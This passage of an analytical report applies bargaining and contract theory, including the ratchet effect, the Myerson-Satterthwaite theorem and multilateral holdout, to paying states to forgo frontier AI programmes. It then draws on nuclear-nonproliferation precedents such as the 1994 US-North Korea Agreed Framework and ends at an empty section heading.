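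Laffont and Tirole describe a case, studied by Baron and Besanko, in which the regulator must treat the firm fairly in the second year and the firm must stay. Separation is possible under those conditions. But a state can leave whenever it likes, so without a court to enforce the deal, the payer needs something like escrow to make leaving costly.

Alternatively, the payer could set the prices in advance, and only an independent assessor would see the evidence. With only one state, the payer can work out the assessor's finding from the size of the payment. With many states, the payer could put a lump sum into a fund, which would pay each state according to its contract. The payer would then learn how many states were weak but not which ones.

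Cardella and Depew's experiment gives some reason to think this could help. When the second-period piece rate depended on the output of a whole group, people hardly held back, since each could leave the restraint to the others. But when the group could talk beforehand, as governments can, they held back again. A later government might also demand the assessor's records, so keeping as few as possible would be safer.

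A state could also disclose its capability gradually, with a payment for each step. Neither side has to trust the other for long, so the arrangement needs no court to enforce it and can last through a change of government until the next step. Jeitschko and Normann's model isn't about renewals, but it shows that different types sometimes pool by sending the same signal when signals are exact, whereas noise leads them to behave differently and gradually reveal themselves. Noise also led to more signalling in their experiments.

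How much this helps depends on how close the payer is to changing its offer. A payer that thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the state is capable offers 10, but switches to 2 if a little evidence lowers that chance below 4/9. A weak state could therefore lose 8 a year by taking even the first step. If the payer starts with an estimate of 0.9, the state can reveal much more before it loses anything.

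In a 2011 laboratory experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, which Cardella and Depew describe, a worker of high or low ability chose high or low output, and the firm then in effect charged a high or low fee for the job. Many high-ability workers chose low output to avoid the high fee, but this behavior almost disappeared when firms competed for workers or workers competed for firms.

Competition probably wouldn't work as well for AI restraint. A worker known to have high ability can get a good offer from another firm, but here the weak state is the one with something to hide, and its restraint is worth only 3. Two payers bidding against each other would raise its payment from 2 to at most 3, while it could get 10 by bluffing. The payers might not bid against each other, since each benefits from any restraint the other buys. Competition among recipients is also limited, because paying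 one state to stop doesn't stop another state's programme. It would help most if the payer could afford only a few contracts, since a state holding out for a high price might then get nothing.

### When capability changes quickly

The analysis so far assumes that a state that is weak this year will still be weak next year, but AI may change too fast for that. Finke estimates that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, which suggests that a state with enough money and chips could become capable between two annual renewals. A change of government can also change a recipient state's reservation value, which depends partly on how much its leaders want frontier AI.

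Suppose a state's type carries over to the second year with some probability and is otherwise drawn again, with the usual 0.3 chance of being capable. The less often types carry over, the less a weak state loses by revealing itself, relative to what a capable state would lose by posing as weak. If the type carries over half the time, the gap between the first-year shares has to be only 0.45 instead of 0.9. But what the payer learned in the first year is also worth less to it in the second:

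| Chance that the type carries over | Gap needed between first-year shares | Payer's average gain in year two if the types separated |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the payer offers 2 in the second year whatever it learned in the first, so no state has a reason to hide, but the payer gains nothing from the information. Even at 50%, a state that truthfully said it was weak has a 15% chance of being capable a year later. If it does become capable, an offer of 2 will no longer stop its programme.

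A payer that could make binding long-term contracts would benefit from this uncertainty. Laffont and Tirole cite earlier work showing that if types are drawn afresh each period, the best long-term contract is fully efficient from the second period on, because the agent has no private information about later periods when it signs. In 2005, Marco Battaglini studied an intermediate case, in which a seller faces a customer whose tastes change but tend to persist. The seller supplies the efficient amount once the customer has reported a high value. Until then it supplies less, but the shortfall shrinks over time. Applied to restraint, this means that a state that had once said it was weak would give up its whole programme in every later year, even if it had since become capable. The payer would gradually ask more of states that kept saying they were capable. But these results rely on long-term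 commitments that sovereign states could abandon, and a state that had unexpectedly become capable would have the most reason to do so.

When AI is changing quickly, a state may not know its own prospects either. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* studies an employer and a worker who are equally unsure how hard a job is. If the worker secretly shirks, the employer concludes that the job is hard, which improves the worker's later terms. A government could similarly exaggerate the damage from a year of restraint to get a larger payment next time, perhaps by blaming the restraint for every technology company that left the country.

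Signing shorter contracts to keep up with fast progress makes the ratchet stronger, because the payer has more renewals at which to use what it has learned. If the payer splits the two years into four half-year contracts and types don't change, the gap needed between the first shares rises from 0.9 to about 2.7, which is impossible. A longer contract could instead tie payments to a public measure of AI progress, such as the computing power used to train the leading models. Payments would then keep up with general progress without the payer having to reassess each state, although a state that advanced much faster than the others would still have a reason to leave.

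## Can any bargaining procedure be efficient when reservation values are private?

So far the payer has chosen terms to suit itself, and it has sometimes passed up worthwhile deals to avoid paying rent. A neutral mediator could instead design a procedure meant to close every deal that makes the two sides better off in total. But the mediator would also have to deal with the payer's secret. The state doesn't know how much its restraint is worth to the payer, and the payer has a reason to understate this, because a state that knew its restraint was worth 20 would hold out for more than 10.

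Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that when both sides' reservation values are private, no voluntary procedure can close every worthwhile deal without money from a third party.

### What the theorem rules out

Let *v* be the state's reservation value and *w* the worth of its restraint to the payer. Each side knows its own number and has only a rough idea of the other's. The theorem assumes that the two numbers are independent, that each could lie anywhere in some range, and that neither side minds risk. It also assumes that the ranges overlap, so the state might value its programme more than the payer values stopping it. No procedure then has all of these properties:

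- *Efficiency*: the state stops its programme whenever *w* is greater than *v*, and keeps it whenever *v* is greater than *w*.
- *Incentive compatibility*: each side does best by reporting its value honestly if it expects the other to do so.
- *Voluntary participation*: each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would by staying away.
- *No outside money*: the state receives exactly what the payer pays.

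By the revelation principle, this covers every form of bargaining, including months of haggling, sealed offers and talks through a mediator.

### Why the money runs out

Suppose both ranges run from 0 to 1. One way to get the state to report *v* honestly is to pay it *w*, the full worth of its restraint to the payer, whenever it stops. Its report then affects whether the deal happens but not the price, and it wants the deal exactly when *w* exceeds *v*. For the same reason, the payer will report *w* honestly if it pays only *v*. But together these payments leave every deal short of money by *w* − *v*, the whole gain from the deal.

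The proof shows that no other system of payments needs less money on average. As in the earlier menu for a whole range of states, a state's expected gain must rise as *v* falls, at a rate equal to its chance of a deal. The expected gain of the type with the highest *v*, which must be at least zero, therefore determines the expected gain of every other type. The same argument applies to the payer, starting from the lowest *w*. Even if both extreme types gain zero, the two sides' expected gains add up to more than the deals produce on average.

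For ranges that overlap only partly, the average shortfall is

∫ *F*(*t*) (1 − *G*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that *v* is below *t*, *G*(*t*) is the chance that *w* is below *t*, and *t* runs from the payer's lowest possible value to the state's highest. The expression inside the integral is the chance that both sides would agree to a price of *t*. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this shortfall is also the smallest outside subsidy that would make full efficiency possible.

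### How much the best procedure loses

Suppose *v* and *w* are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A deal is then worth making half the time, and the average gain is 1/6, counting cases with no deal as zero. Getting both sides to report their values honestly requires giving the state an average gain of 1/6 and the payer another 1/6. The deals produce only half of that total, so an outsider would have to contribute the remaining 1/6 on average.

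Without that subsidy, *w* must exceed *v* by at least 1/2 on average among the deals that close. Among all worthwhile deals, the average difference is 1/3. The best procedure therefore drops the deals with the smallest gains, those where *w* exceeds *v* by less than 1/4. Its expected gain is 9/64 instead of the possible 1/6, a loss of about 16%, and it closes deals in 28% of cases instead of 50%.

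A simple game achieves this. Each side writes down a price, and if the payer's price is at least as high as the state's, they make a deal at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which the state asks for ⅔*v* + 1/4 and the payer offers ⅔*w* + 1/12. If the programme is worth *v* = 0.4 to the state and restraint is worth *w* = 0.6 to the payer, the state asks for about 0.52 and the payer offers about 0.48. They fail to agree, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

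Other procedures do a little worse overall:

| Procedure | Deals closed | Total gain | Payer's gain | State's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values known | 50% | 0.167 | depends on price | depends on price |
| Split the difference | 28% | 0.141 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Payer names a final price | 25% | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The payer gains most by naming a final price, which in this example is half of what restraint is worth to it. A payer with the power to choose the procedure would therefore choose this one, even though it wastes more of the total gains from a deal.

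The loss is much smaller when the payer usually has more at stake than the state. Suppose *v* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 2 to 10 and *w* anywhere from 8 to 16, so the ranges overlap only between 8 and 10. A deal is then worth making in 97% of possible pairings, and the best procedure closes a deal in 83% of pairings. The deals it misses are worth so little that it loses only about 3.5% of the total gain. If the payer believes frontier AI could be catastrophic, the theorem may therefore matter less than its fame suggests.

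Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that when the two values are independent, the best procedure always captures at least half of the full gain, and that in some cases it can't capture more. Previous work had placed this guarantee between 32% and 74%. The best procedure is often complicated and depends on how likely each value is, which a mediator would be unlikely to know. Simpler procedures can also limit the loss. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that trading at a fixed price loses at most half of the gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Tossing a coin to decide which side names a final price always captures at least 32%, according to earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite.

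### Where the theorem does not apply

An efficient procedure is easy to design if only the state's own value is private and the state knows *w*, the value of restraint to the payer. The state asks for a price of *w* whenever its programme is worth less than *w* to it, and the payer accepts. Every worthwhile deal closes, but the state gets all the gain, so a payer would have little reason to choose this procedure.

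A fixed price is efficient if the range of values the payer might place on restraint doesn't overlap with the range of possible reservation values. In the earlier example, where restraint was worth 12 and no reservation value exceeded 10, any price from 10 to 12 would have closed every deal. The payer offered 7 only because it preferred to keep a larger share of the gains, even though fewer deals would close.

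The theorem can also fail if only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, all equally likely. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and at a fixed price of 2 they trade only in that case. If there is even a small chance of every value between each side's two values, no procedure is fully efficient, though a price of 2 would still come very close.

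Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth strongly affects how much they value the object. They find that realistic degrees of risk aversion can be enough even when the parties know little about each other. It is unclear whether this would help two large governments, because the sums involved may be small relative to their budgets.

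If *v* and *w* are correlated, making each side's payment depend on the other side's report could in principle remove the rents, as tying payments to trade statistics did earlier. But someone would again have to collect large sums from a government after an unlucky result.

The two sides could also sign before either knows its own value. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet that is efficient and needs no outside money, but a party that already knows its value may expect to lose under it. Like early contracts for restraint, the scheme would need a way to hold that party to the deal.

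Finally, an outsider could supply the missing money. This is more plausible for AI than for most trades, since countries that are neither paying nor stopping would presumably benefit from restraint. But the outsider has to be willing to lose money. Myerson and Satterthwaite find that a profit-maximising broker would close deals in the 0-to-1 example only when *w* exceeds *v* by at least 1/2, which happens in one case out of eight.

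### When one secret is enough

The theorem assumes that the payer's value does not depend on the state's. In the running example it does, because restraint is worth 20 to the payer if the state is capable and only 3 if it is weak. Samuelson showed in 1984 that this kind of dependence can make efficiency impossible even when only one side has private information.

A fully efficient procedure would have to stop both types' programmes. That means paying each type at least 10, and the payer would then lose 1.9 on average. Letting the state name its price doesn't solve this, because a weak state could also name 10.

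A mediator who maximised the total gain while ensuring that the payer broke even could do better than the payer's own best offer. The mediator would buy all of a weak state's programme for about 4.2 and 27% of a capable state's for 2.7. If the danger is all-or-nothing, the 27% could be a 27% chance of buying the whole programme. The total gain would be about 1.5, compared with 0.7 if the payer offers 2 to everyone and 3.7 if it knows the state's type. Even an ideal mediator would therefore achieve only 41% of the gain possible with full information, and the payer would get none of that gain.

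This is below the half that Liu and colleagues guarantee, which is possible because their proof covers only values that are independent of each other. When the values are linked, there is no guaranteed minimum. In the version of Akerlof's used-car problem where restraint was worth 1.5 times the reservation value, every deal was worthwhile, but no procedure could achieve any of them. This looks like a more serious obstacle for AI restraint than the 1983 theorem, because the payer's benefit depends heavily on how capable the state is.

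### Agreements that need every state's consent

An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several papers showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. In an ordinary market, a seller who asks too much loses the sale to someone else. But a payer that needs particular states to forgo frontier AI can't replace one that holds out for more money.

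Suppose a payer wants a group of states to stop developing frontier AI. It gains 8 per state if all of them stop, and nothing if even one continues. Each state's reservation value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 2 to 10. The average is 6, so with a large group the deal is almost certainly worthwhile. But in a large group, any one state's claim has little effect on whether the deal goes ahead, so each state risks little by claiming 10. If the payer paid every state 10, it would lose 2 per state.

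The table shows how often the best possible procedure reaches agreement if the payer has to break even on average.

| Number of states | Chance that the deal is worthwhile | Chance that it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99% | 21% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied a group deciding whether to pay for something that would benefit all its members, where each member could refuse. They proved in 1990 that as the group grows, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero even when the project is almost certainly worth its cost. The same problem would affect a coalition of governments raising money to pay a single state, since each could claim that it wasn't very worried about AI and leave the others to pay. Economists have applied similar reasoning to climate treaties.

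The payer can avoid most of the problem by not insisting on unanimity. If each state's restraint is worth 8 to the payer regardless of what the others do, the payer can offer each state 8 separately, and every state with a lower reservation value will accept. If the payer needs a large group but not a complete one, it can make the payments conditional on enough states signing. With fifty states, a price of 8 and a threshold of 70%, the agreement would take effect about 84% of the time. The hard case is a race between two or three leading states, each willing to stop only if the others do. Having so few states helps, but the agreement needs all of them.

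### Starting from somewhere else

The theorem depends partly on who controls what before bargaining starts. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer studied partners who jointly own a business and want to transfer it to whichever of them values it most. Full efficiency is impossible when one partner owns everything, which is the same problem as before, but it becomes possible when the shares are fairly equal. With two partners whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, full efficiency is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%.

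A partner who owns half of the business doesn't know in advance whether they will buy or sell. If they exaggerate how much the business is worth to them to get a better price for their half, they may have to buy the other half for too much. These opposing temptations resemble the countervailing incentives that eliminated the rent of middling states in the earlier example with set-up costs.

For AI restraint, the equivalent of ownership is the right to decide whether a programme runs. If a treaty already limited a state to half of its programme, the payer could buy the other half or the state could buy back the half it had given up, and the two could reach an efficient result. In 2011, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that, under fairly broad conditions, bargaining can be efficient if the starting point matches the average efficient outcome. In the 0-to-1 example, it is efficient to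 stop the programme in half of all cases, so a treaty that halved it would be a suitable starting point.

That starting point is hard to reach, because a state that now controls its whole programme won't give up half of it for nothing, and bargaining over the price of that half raises the original problem again. States might find it easier to agree on limits well above anything they can currently build, because none would have to give up an existing programme and few would know how much they would later want to exceed the limit.

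### Threats and the value of refusing

This section has so far treated reservation values as fixed, but what a state or a payer gets by refusing depends on what the other side does next. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, analyse a seller who takes advantage of this. They had in mind Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union and received large payments from the United States and Russia for giving them up. Neither country wanted the missiles for itself, but both feared that somebody else would get them.

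Suppose a state could sell its frontier model to either of two rival powers. Each would gain 3 by buying it and lose 5 if the other bought it. The state can demand 5 from each rival and threaten to sell to the other if it refuses. Both pay, so the state collects 10 and sells to nobody. If it sold the model to one of them, it could collect at most 8, because the buyer would pay 3 for the model and 5 to keep it from the other rival, which would pay nothing. Not selling is also the efficient outcome, since the buyer would gain 3 from a sale and its rival would lose 5.

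When buyers have private information, the seller can still make them pay by threatening to sell to a rival, but the outcome is no longer efficient. In a two-buyer example from Jehiel and colleagues, each buyer's value for the weapon, and the harm it would do to the other by having it, can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the weapon pays 3/8. The seller collects about 1.11 on average, and it could have collected 1 by never selling. But it sometimes sells when the harm exceeds the benefit. A buyer's willingness to pay doesn't depend on the harm it would do to others, so the seller can't find out how large that harm is.

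After it has been paid, the seller also has to keep its promise not to sell. Ukraine could do this by dismantling its weapons. A state could delete an AI model, but it would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy.

The payer can also make threats. Suppose that in the running example it can impose chip controls that would halve the value of any programme whose owner refuses its offer. The reservation values fall from 10 and 2 to 5 and 1. Offering 5 to every state now yields an average gain of 3.1, so the payer no longer leaves capable states out. The controls lower the price and narrow the gap between the types from 8 to 4, which halves the weak state's rent. Including capable states is better for the payer than excluding them only if the controls cut the value of programmes by more than about 30%.

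A penalty that costs every refusing state the same amount works less well. If the penalty is 5, the payer can again offer 5 to everyone and gain 3.1. But the gap between the types is still 8. If the penalty costs the payer nothing to impose, the payer would gain more, 4.2, by charging weak states 3 to escape it and letting capable states suffer it. The payer would then be extorting the states that matter least while the dangerous programmes continued.

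These threats don't contradict the theorem, because they make participation less voluntary. A capable state that accepts 5 for a programme worth 10 is worse off than if the payer had left it alone, so it has good reason to hide its programme, look for other chip suppliers or make threats of its own. The payer must also be willing to carry out the threat if a state refuses, even when that hurts its own chip companies. The same condition applies to the throttling that Goldstein and Salib propose for China.

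### How much real bargainers lose

The theorem gives the minimum loss that private information must cause. Real negotiators may lose much more, though they may lose less if they are unusually frank with each other.

The best field evidence comes from used cars. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations in which American car dealers tried to buy cars from other dealers, banks and rental companies after an auction had failed to reach the seller's secret minimum price. Larsen used the auction bids and sellers' responses to the first offer to estimate what the cars were worth to both sides. About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Overall, the two sides lost between 12% and 23% of the possible gains from trade.

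Very little of this loss was unavoidable. Under the best procedure the theorem allows, private information would have cost only about $9 to $59 per car. Actual bargaining fell short of that procedure by $377 to $1,123 for cars sold by dealers, and by $223 to $834 for those sold by large companies. Larsen suggests that the bargainers may have settled into inefficient habits, that taking turns making offers may be a poor method, or that the ideal procedure may be too complicated to use.

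Mediators seem to help bargainers reach deals. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang) compared the employees who relay offers by phone in this used-car market and found that high performers were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. They did so by helping the two sides agree faster, rather than by continuing to push those who disagreed. Governments know less about each other's AI programmes than dealers know about cars, so the unavoidable part of the loss from private information would probably be larger for them.

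In laboratory experiments reported in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), people played the game in which each side names a price. Players who could talk beforehand closed more of the worthwhile deals than any equilibrium allows, especially if they met face to face. They often did so by agreeing on a single price that reflected both of their values. This doesn't disprove the theorem, which assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* (Saran) shows that a small proportion of players who always tell the truth could account for the results.

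Letting the parties talk doesn't entirely remove the inefficiency. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) used a setting in which the seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90. Full efficiency was possible in theory if one type on each side named a price of 30 and the other named 70. The players didn't reach it, even after talking face to face, because some misstated their values and the talks broke down.

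Trust between the parties also matters. In *Trust and Truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2009), pairs of people bargained after playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Communication made bargaining substantially more efficient for pairs who had both cooperated, but had no significant effect when one of them had defected. People who had cooperated also lied more about their values to partners who had defected. Rival governments with a record of broken agreements would probably resemble the pairs in which one person had defected.

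Communication also seems to help outside the laboratory, though less. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting buyers on computers, but not on phones, attach messages to their offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, estimate that the messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among people who used them. The effect grew over the first four weeks, apparently because regular sellers were learning what to write.

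Backus and colleagues also mention a 2014 experiment by Eyal Ert and others that is closer to the payer's situation. In that experiment, which resembled Akerlof's used-car problem, communication made people more sceptical, so more negotiations failed. A payer listening to a state describe its AI programme would have the same grounds for scepticism. However, the payer could ask inspectors to check a claim about capability, which it could not do with a price.

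## What happened when states were paid to give up nuclear programmes?

Nuclear weapons programmes are probably the closest precedent for paying a state to forgo frontier AI. Outsiders can't be sure how far a secret programme has got or how much its government wants the bomb, and several governments have accepted fuel, aid or diplomatic favours in return for restraint. The governments that paid could also have attacked, an option the running example leaves out.

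### Paying, attacking or doing nothing

Benson and Wen (2010) put these options into one model in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*. A weaker government, the aspirant, secretly decides whether to build nuclear weapons. A stronger one, which corresponds to the payer, can then attack, offer to pay for verified disarmament, or do nothing. A *motivated* aspirant values having the weapons at *v*, while a *normal* one values them at nothing and wouldn't be dangerous with them. The motivated type resembles a capable state and the normal type a weak one, although the payer is uncertain about how much the state wants weapons, not whether it could build them. Let *p* be the chance that the state is motivated, and *w* the harm to the payer if a motivated state keeps its weapons.

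If the payer can predict whether each type will arm, it never pays. A motivated state that has armed will accept only *v* or more, while a state that hasn't armed will accept anything. If the payer were certain to offer *v*, neither type would arm, because a state could collect *v* without the expense of arming. But the payer has no reason to pay a state it knows is unarmed, so it wouldn't make the offer.

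Three predictable outcomes remain. In the first, weapons cost more than they are worth to either type of state, so neither type arms and the payer offers nothing. In the second, a motivated state is dangerous enough that both types may arm because they expect an attack, and the payer attacks because it expects them to be armed. In the third, only the motivated type arms, and the payer tolerates the risk because paying or fighting would be worse for it.

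The payer offers money only when both types sometimes arm and sometimes don't, and it must then be equally willing to pay and to attack. With the costs from an example in Benson and Wen's proofs, multiplied by ten, an attack costs the payer 3 if the state is armed and 1 if it isn't, and *p* is 0.5. Let *v* be 2 and *w* be 6. If a motivated state arms 80% of the time and a normal one 20% of the time, the payer faces an armed state half the time. An attack therefore costs it 2 on average, the same as paying *v*. Doing nothing would cost it 2.4 on average, because there is a 0.4 chance that the state is both motivated and armed, which would cost it *w*.

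The state must also be indifferent between arming and not arming. Since the payer offers *v* whether or not the state has armed, weapons help the state only if the payer attacks. If building them costs a quarter of what they would be worth in a war, the state is indifferent when the payer attacks a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the payer offers 2 and both types accept. The normal type gets 2 for giving up something it didn't value, so its whole payment is information rent.

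An offer of this kind requires that

*v* ≤ *p* × *w*.

The payment must be no larger than the probability that the state is motivated times the harm a motivated state could do. The same limit applied in the running example when a weak state's restraint was worth nothing to the payer. The payment must also lie between the cost of attacking an unarmed state and the cost of attacking an armed one, or the payer would either always prefer to pay or always prefer to attack.

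### North Korea, Israel and India

Benson and Wen use this condition to explain why the United States offered North Korea inducements in the 1990s but offered none to Israel or India. They judge that Israel wanted nuclear weapons at least as much as North Korea did, but that Washington worried far less about Israel having them. India's *v* was high because it had China and Pakistan as neighbours and wanted the standing of a nuclear power. By the 1990s, American intelligence thought India had enough material for 20 to 25 weapons. Washington pressed India not to test a weapon and signalled that it could accept an unverified programme.

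North Korea also fits the part of the model about attacks. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. Officials estimated that the resulting war would kill or wound 52,000 American troops, cause 490,000 South Korean military casualties and cost $61 billion, more than almost any payment would have cost.

The contrast supports the idea that payers buy off the states they fear, but it is a weak test of the rest of the model because Benson and Wen had no independent measure of *v* or *w* and inferred them largely from the behaviour they want to explain. Their claim that North Korea wanted weapons less than India did became harder to believe after North Korea left its deal and tested a bomb in 2006. They also place Israel in an outcome in which the payer sometimes attacks, but American policy towards Israel looks more like the predictable outcome in which the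 payer tolerates a motivated state's weapons. Since the payer offers nothing in either outcome, the Israeli case can't show that a state gets paid because it keeps the payer uncertain.

### Early deals and late ones

In Benson and Wen's model the payer makes one offer, but real programmes take years and a payer can approach the state at any point. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe find that the two sides can make a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a damaging conflict. Deals are most likely early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when outsiders believe it is close to success. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, while a late one relies on the threat of immediate conflict. The late deal has to be more generous, even though the threat behind it is harsher.

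The threat behind a late deal is believable because, without a deal, a state would attack its rival once a bomb seemed imminent. Bas and Coe (2016) find this in an earlier model, presented in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. Because the state sees its rival's programme only imperfectly, it may attack by mistake or find that the rival already has a bomb.

A state may also refuse an early deal because it expects a more generous one later. Suppose a state with a rudimentary programme can accept a payment of 4 now or keep building for a year. If it builds, it has a 60% chance of reaching the stage at which the payer would offer 10, and otherwise gets nothing. If the state values next year's gains at 90% of today's, waiting is worth 5.4, so it refuses the 4 unless another year of building costs it more than 1.4. The state therefore has a reason to become more capable,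 whereas the ratchet effect gives a weak state a reason to hide its weakness. The payer could remove the reason to build by promising never to pay for an advanced programme, but it would be tempted to break that promise once the state had one.

Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the history of deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. There have been few such deals. Volpe (2015) estimates in *Proliferation Persuasion* that only a few dozen states have built plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the difficult step in making a bomb, and only some of those states bargained over the plants.

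Volpe also reaches a different conclusion about timing. A state that bargains with its nuclear programme has to make a credible threat to build a bomb and a credible promise not to build one if it gets what it wants. Each technical advance strengthens the threat but makes the promise harder to prove. The state's bargaining position is therefore best when it has just acquired enrichment or reprocessing, a stage that Volpe (2018) calls the "Goldilocks zone" in *Threatening Proliferation*.

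Three cases make up most of the evidence:

- Japan played up the prospect of going nuclear in the 1960s while it sought the return of Okinawa, which the United States then controlled. It had little nuclear capability and could promise restraint cheaply, and the promise lasted partly because governing coalitions in Tokyo came to depend on keeping it.
- North Korea was willing to make such a promise in 1994, when its programme was small. By 2007, after its first test, it was reluctant to disable the programme.
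- Iran began bargaining in 2003, after the exposure of its enrichment plant at Natanz, but factional conflict in Tehran undermined its promises for years. Volpe concludes that a state with an advanced programme can still reassure others, but must bear high costs at the start for modest rewards.

The Japanese case is the least certain of these, since Washington had other reasons to return territory to an ally. Volpe's and Bas and Coe's views could both be right, because a late deal may offer a state more but still leave it with less, given the burden of proving its restraint. But Volpe's view implies that a state with a new enrichment plant should bargain now, while Bas and Coe's implies that it may do better to continue its programme.

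A state will accept payment only if it expects the payments to continue. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel, 2016) argues that they can, because a rival has a reason to keep paying as long as the state could still build a bomb. It also argues that rivals can usually find concessions large enough to make building one not worth the cost. Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, a short account of the same work, adds that the payer needn't offer anything if the state already finds a bomb too expensive or fears a preventive war.

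Spaniel then gives two reasons why states build bombs anyway. A state that expects to lose the ability to build one will not trust its rival to keep paying. And a rival that is unsure what a state can do, or has already done, may do best with an offer that some types of state would refuse. The first reason makes dismantling a programme riskier for the state than pausing it. Experience may have increased this distrust. The American think tank CNAS (2019) argued that Washington had repeatedly punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their programmes.

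Spaniel also finds that raising the cost of building a bomb often benefits both the payer and the state that might have built it. But in Benson and Wen's model, when the payer sometimes makes offers and sometimes attacks, a higher cost only hurts the state, because the payer has to attack more often to keep it undecided. Whether export controls on a technology help or hurt a state that hopes to be paid for restraint may therefore depend on how close the two sides are to war.

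### The Agreed Framework as a contract

The fullest example of such a deal is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the dispute that followed. North Korea reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted in one operation from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that it had extracted plutonium several times since 1989. North Korea then refused them access to two sites and announced that it would leave the treaty.

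In the terms used for AI restraint, North Korea was understating its capability to the inspectors, but it also had a visible capability, its reactors, that it could be paid to give up. The Agreed Framework dealt with the reactors first.

| When | What North Korea had to do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| From November 1994 | Freeze five nuclear facilities and let the IAEA monitor them | 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the new reactors were ready |
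| Before the key nuclear parts arrived | Settle the IAEA's questions about its past plutonium production | The parts needed to finish two light-water reactors |
| As the reactors neared completion | Dismantle the old facilities and send the spent fuel abroad | Two working reactors, with a target date of 2003 |

The American side saw light-water reactors as harder to use for weapons than the reactors they would replace. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* puts the project's cost at $4.6 billion, of which South Korea had promised 70%. The United States paid for much of the fuel oil, and Congress provided $35 million for it in 1999.

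The freeze worked as far as inspectors could tell. They stayed in the country continuously, sealed equipment, installed cameras and inspected some areas with 20 to 60 minutes' notice. William Perry, who was defense secretary in 1994, said in a briefing reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Perry Albright Press Briefing* (2015) that without the freeze, Yongbyon could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs in the first five years.

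The weakness of the deal with North Korea was that inspectors would check its past plutonium production, and so learn how capable it already was, only after years of reactor construction. Any delay in building the reactors also delayed the check. Workers broke ground in August 1997, and a year later there was still no delivery schedule. Meanwhile the evidence was deteriorating. GAO reports that North Korea would not let inspectors monitor the liquid waste tanks, which held evidence of the programme's history, or measure the plutonium in its spent fuel. The IAEA warned repeatedly that it might lose any chance of verifying North Korea's 1992 declaration.

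North Korea also kept the ability to restart its programme. It told inspectors that it had to run part of the plutonium plant every month so that the plant would work if the deal collapsed. This fits Spaniel's argument, because the ability to restart gave the United States a continuing reason to pay.

The freeze also covered only five named sites, which left the rest of the country to be searched for other nuclear work. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that needed none of the frozen facilities. Fuel deliveries stopped soon afterwards. In *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*, Hecker reports North Korean officials as saying that the American actions of November 2002 had made the Framework no longer worthwhile, so they ended inspections, left the treaty and resumed making plutonium. North Korea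 denied the enrichment programme for years, then showed Hecker and other American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010.

The United States and its partners got about eight years without new plutonium from Yongbyon, and never had to deliver the reactors. For a payer mainly worried about the next few years, that may have been a good bargain. But they paid for restraint they could see and knew little about what North Korea had kept, which is the weakness of light checks on a state that has reason to hide things.

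### Paying to see an empty tunnel

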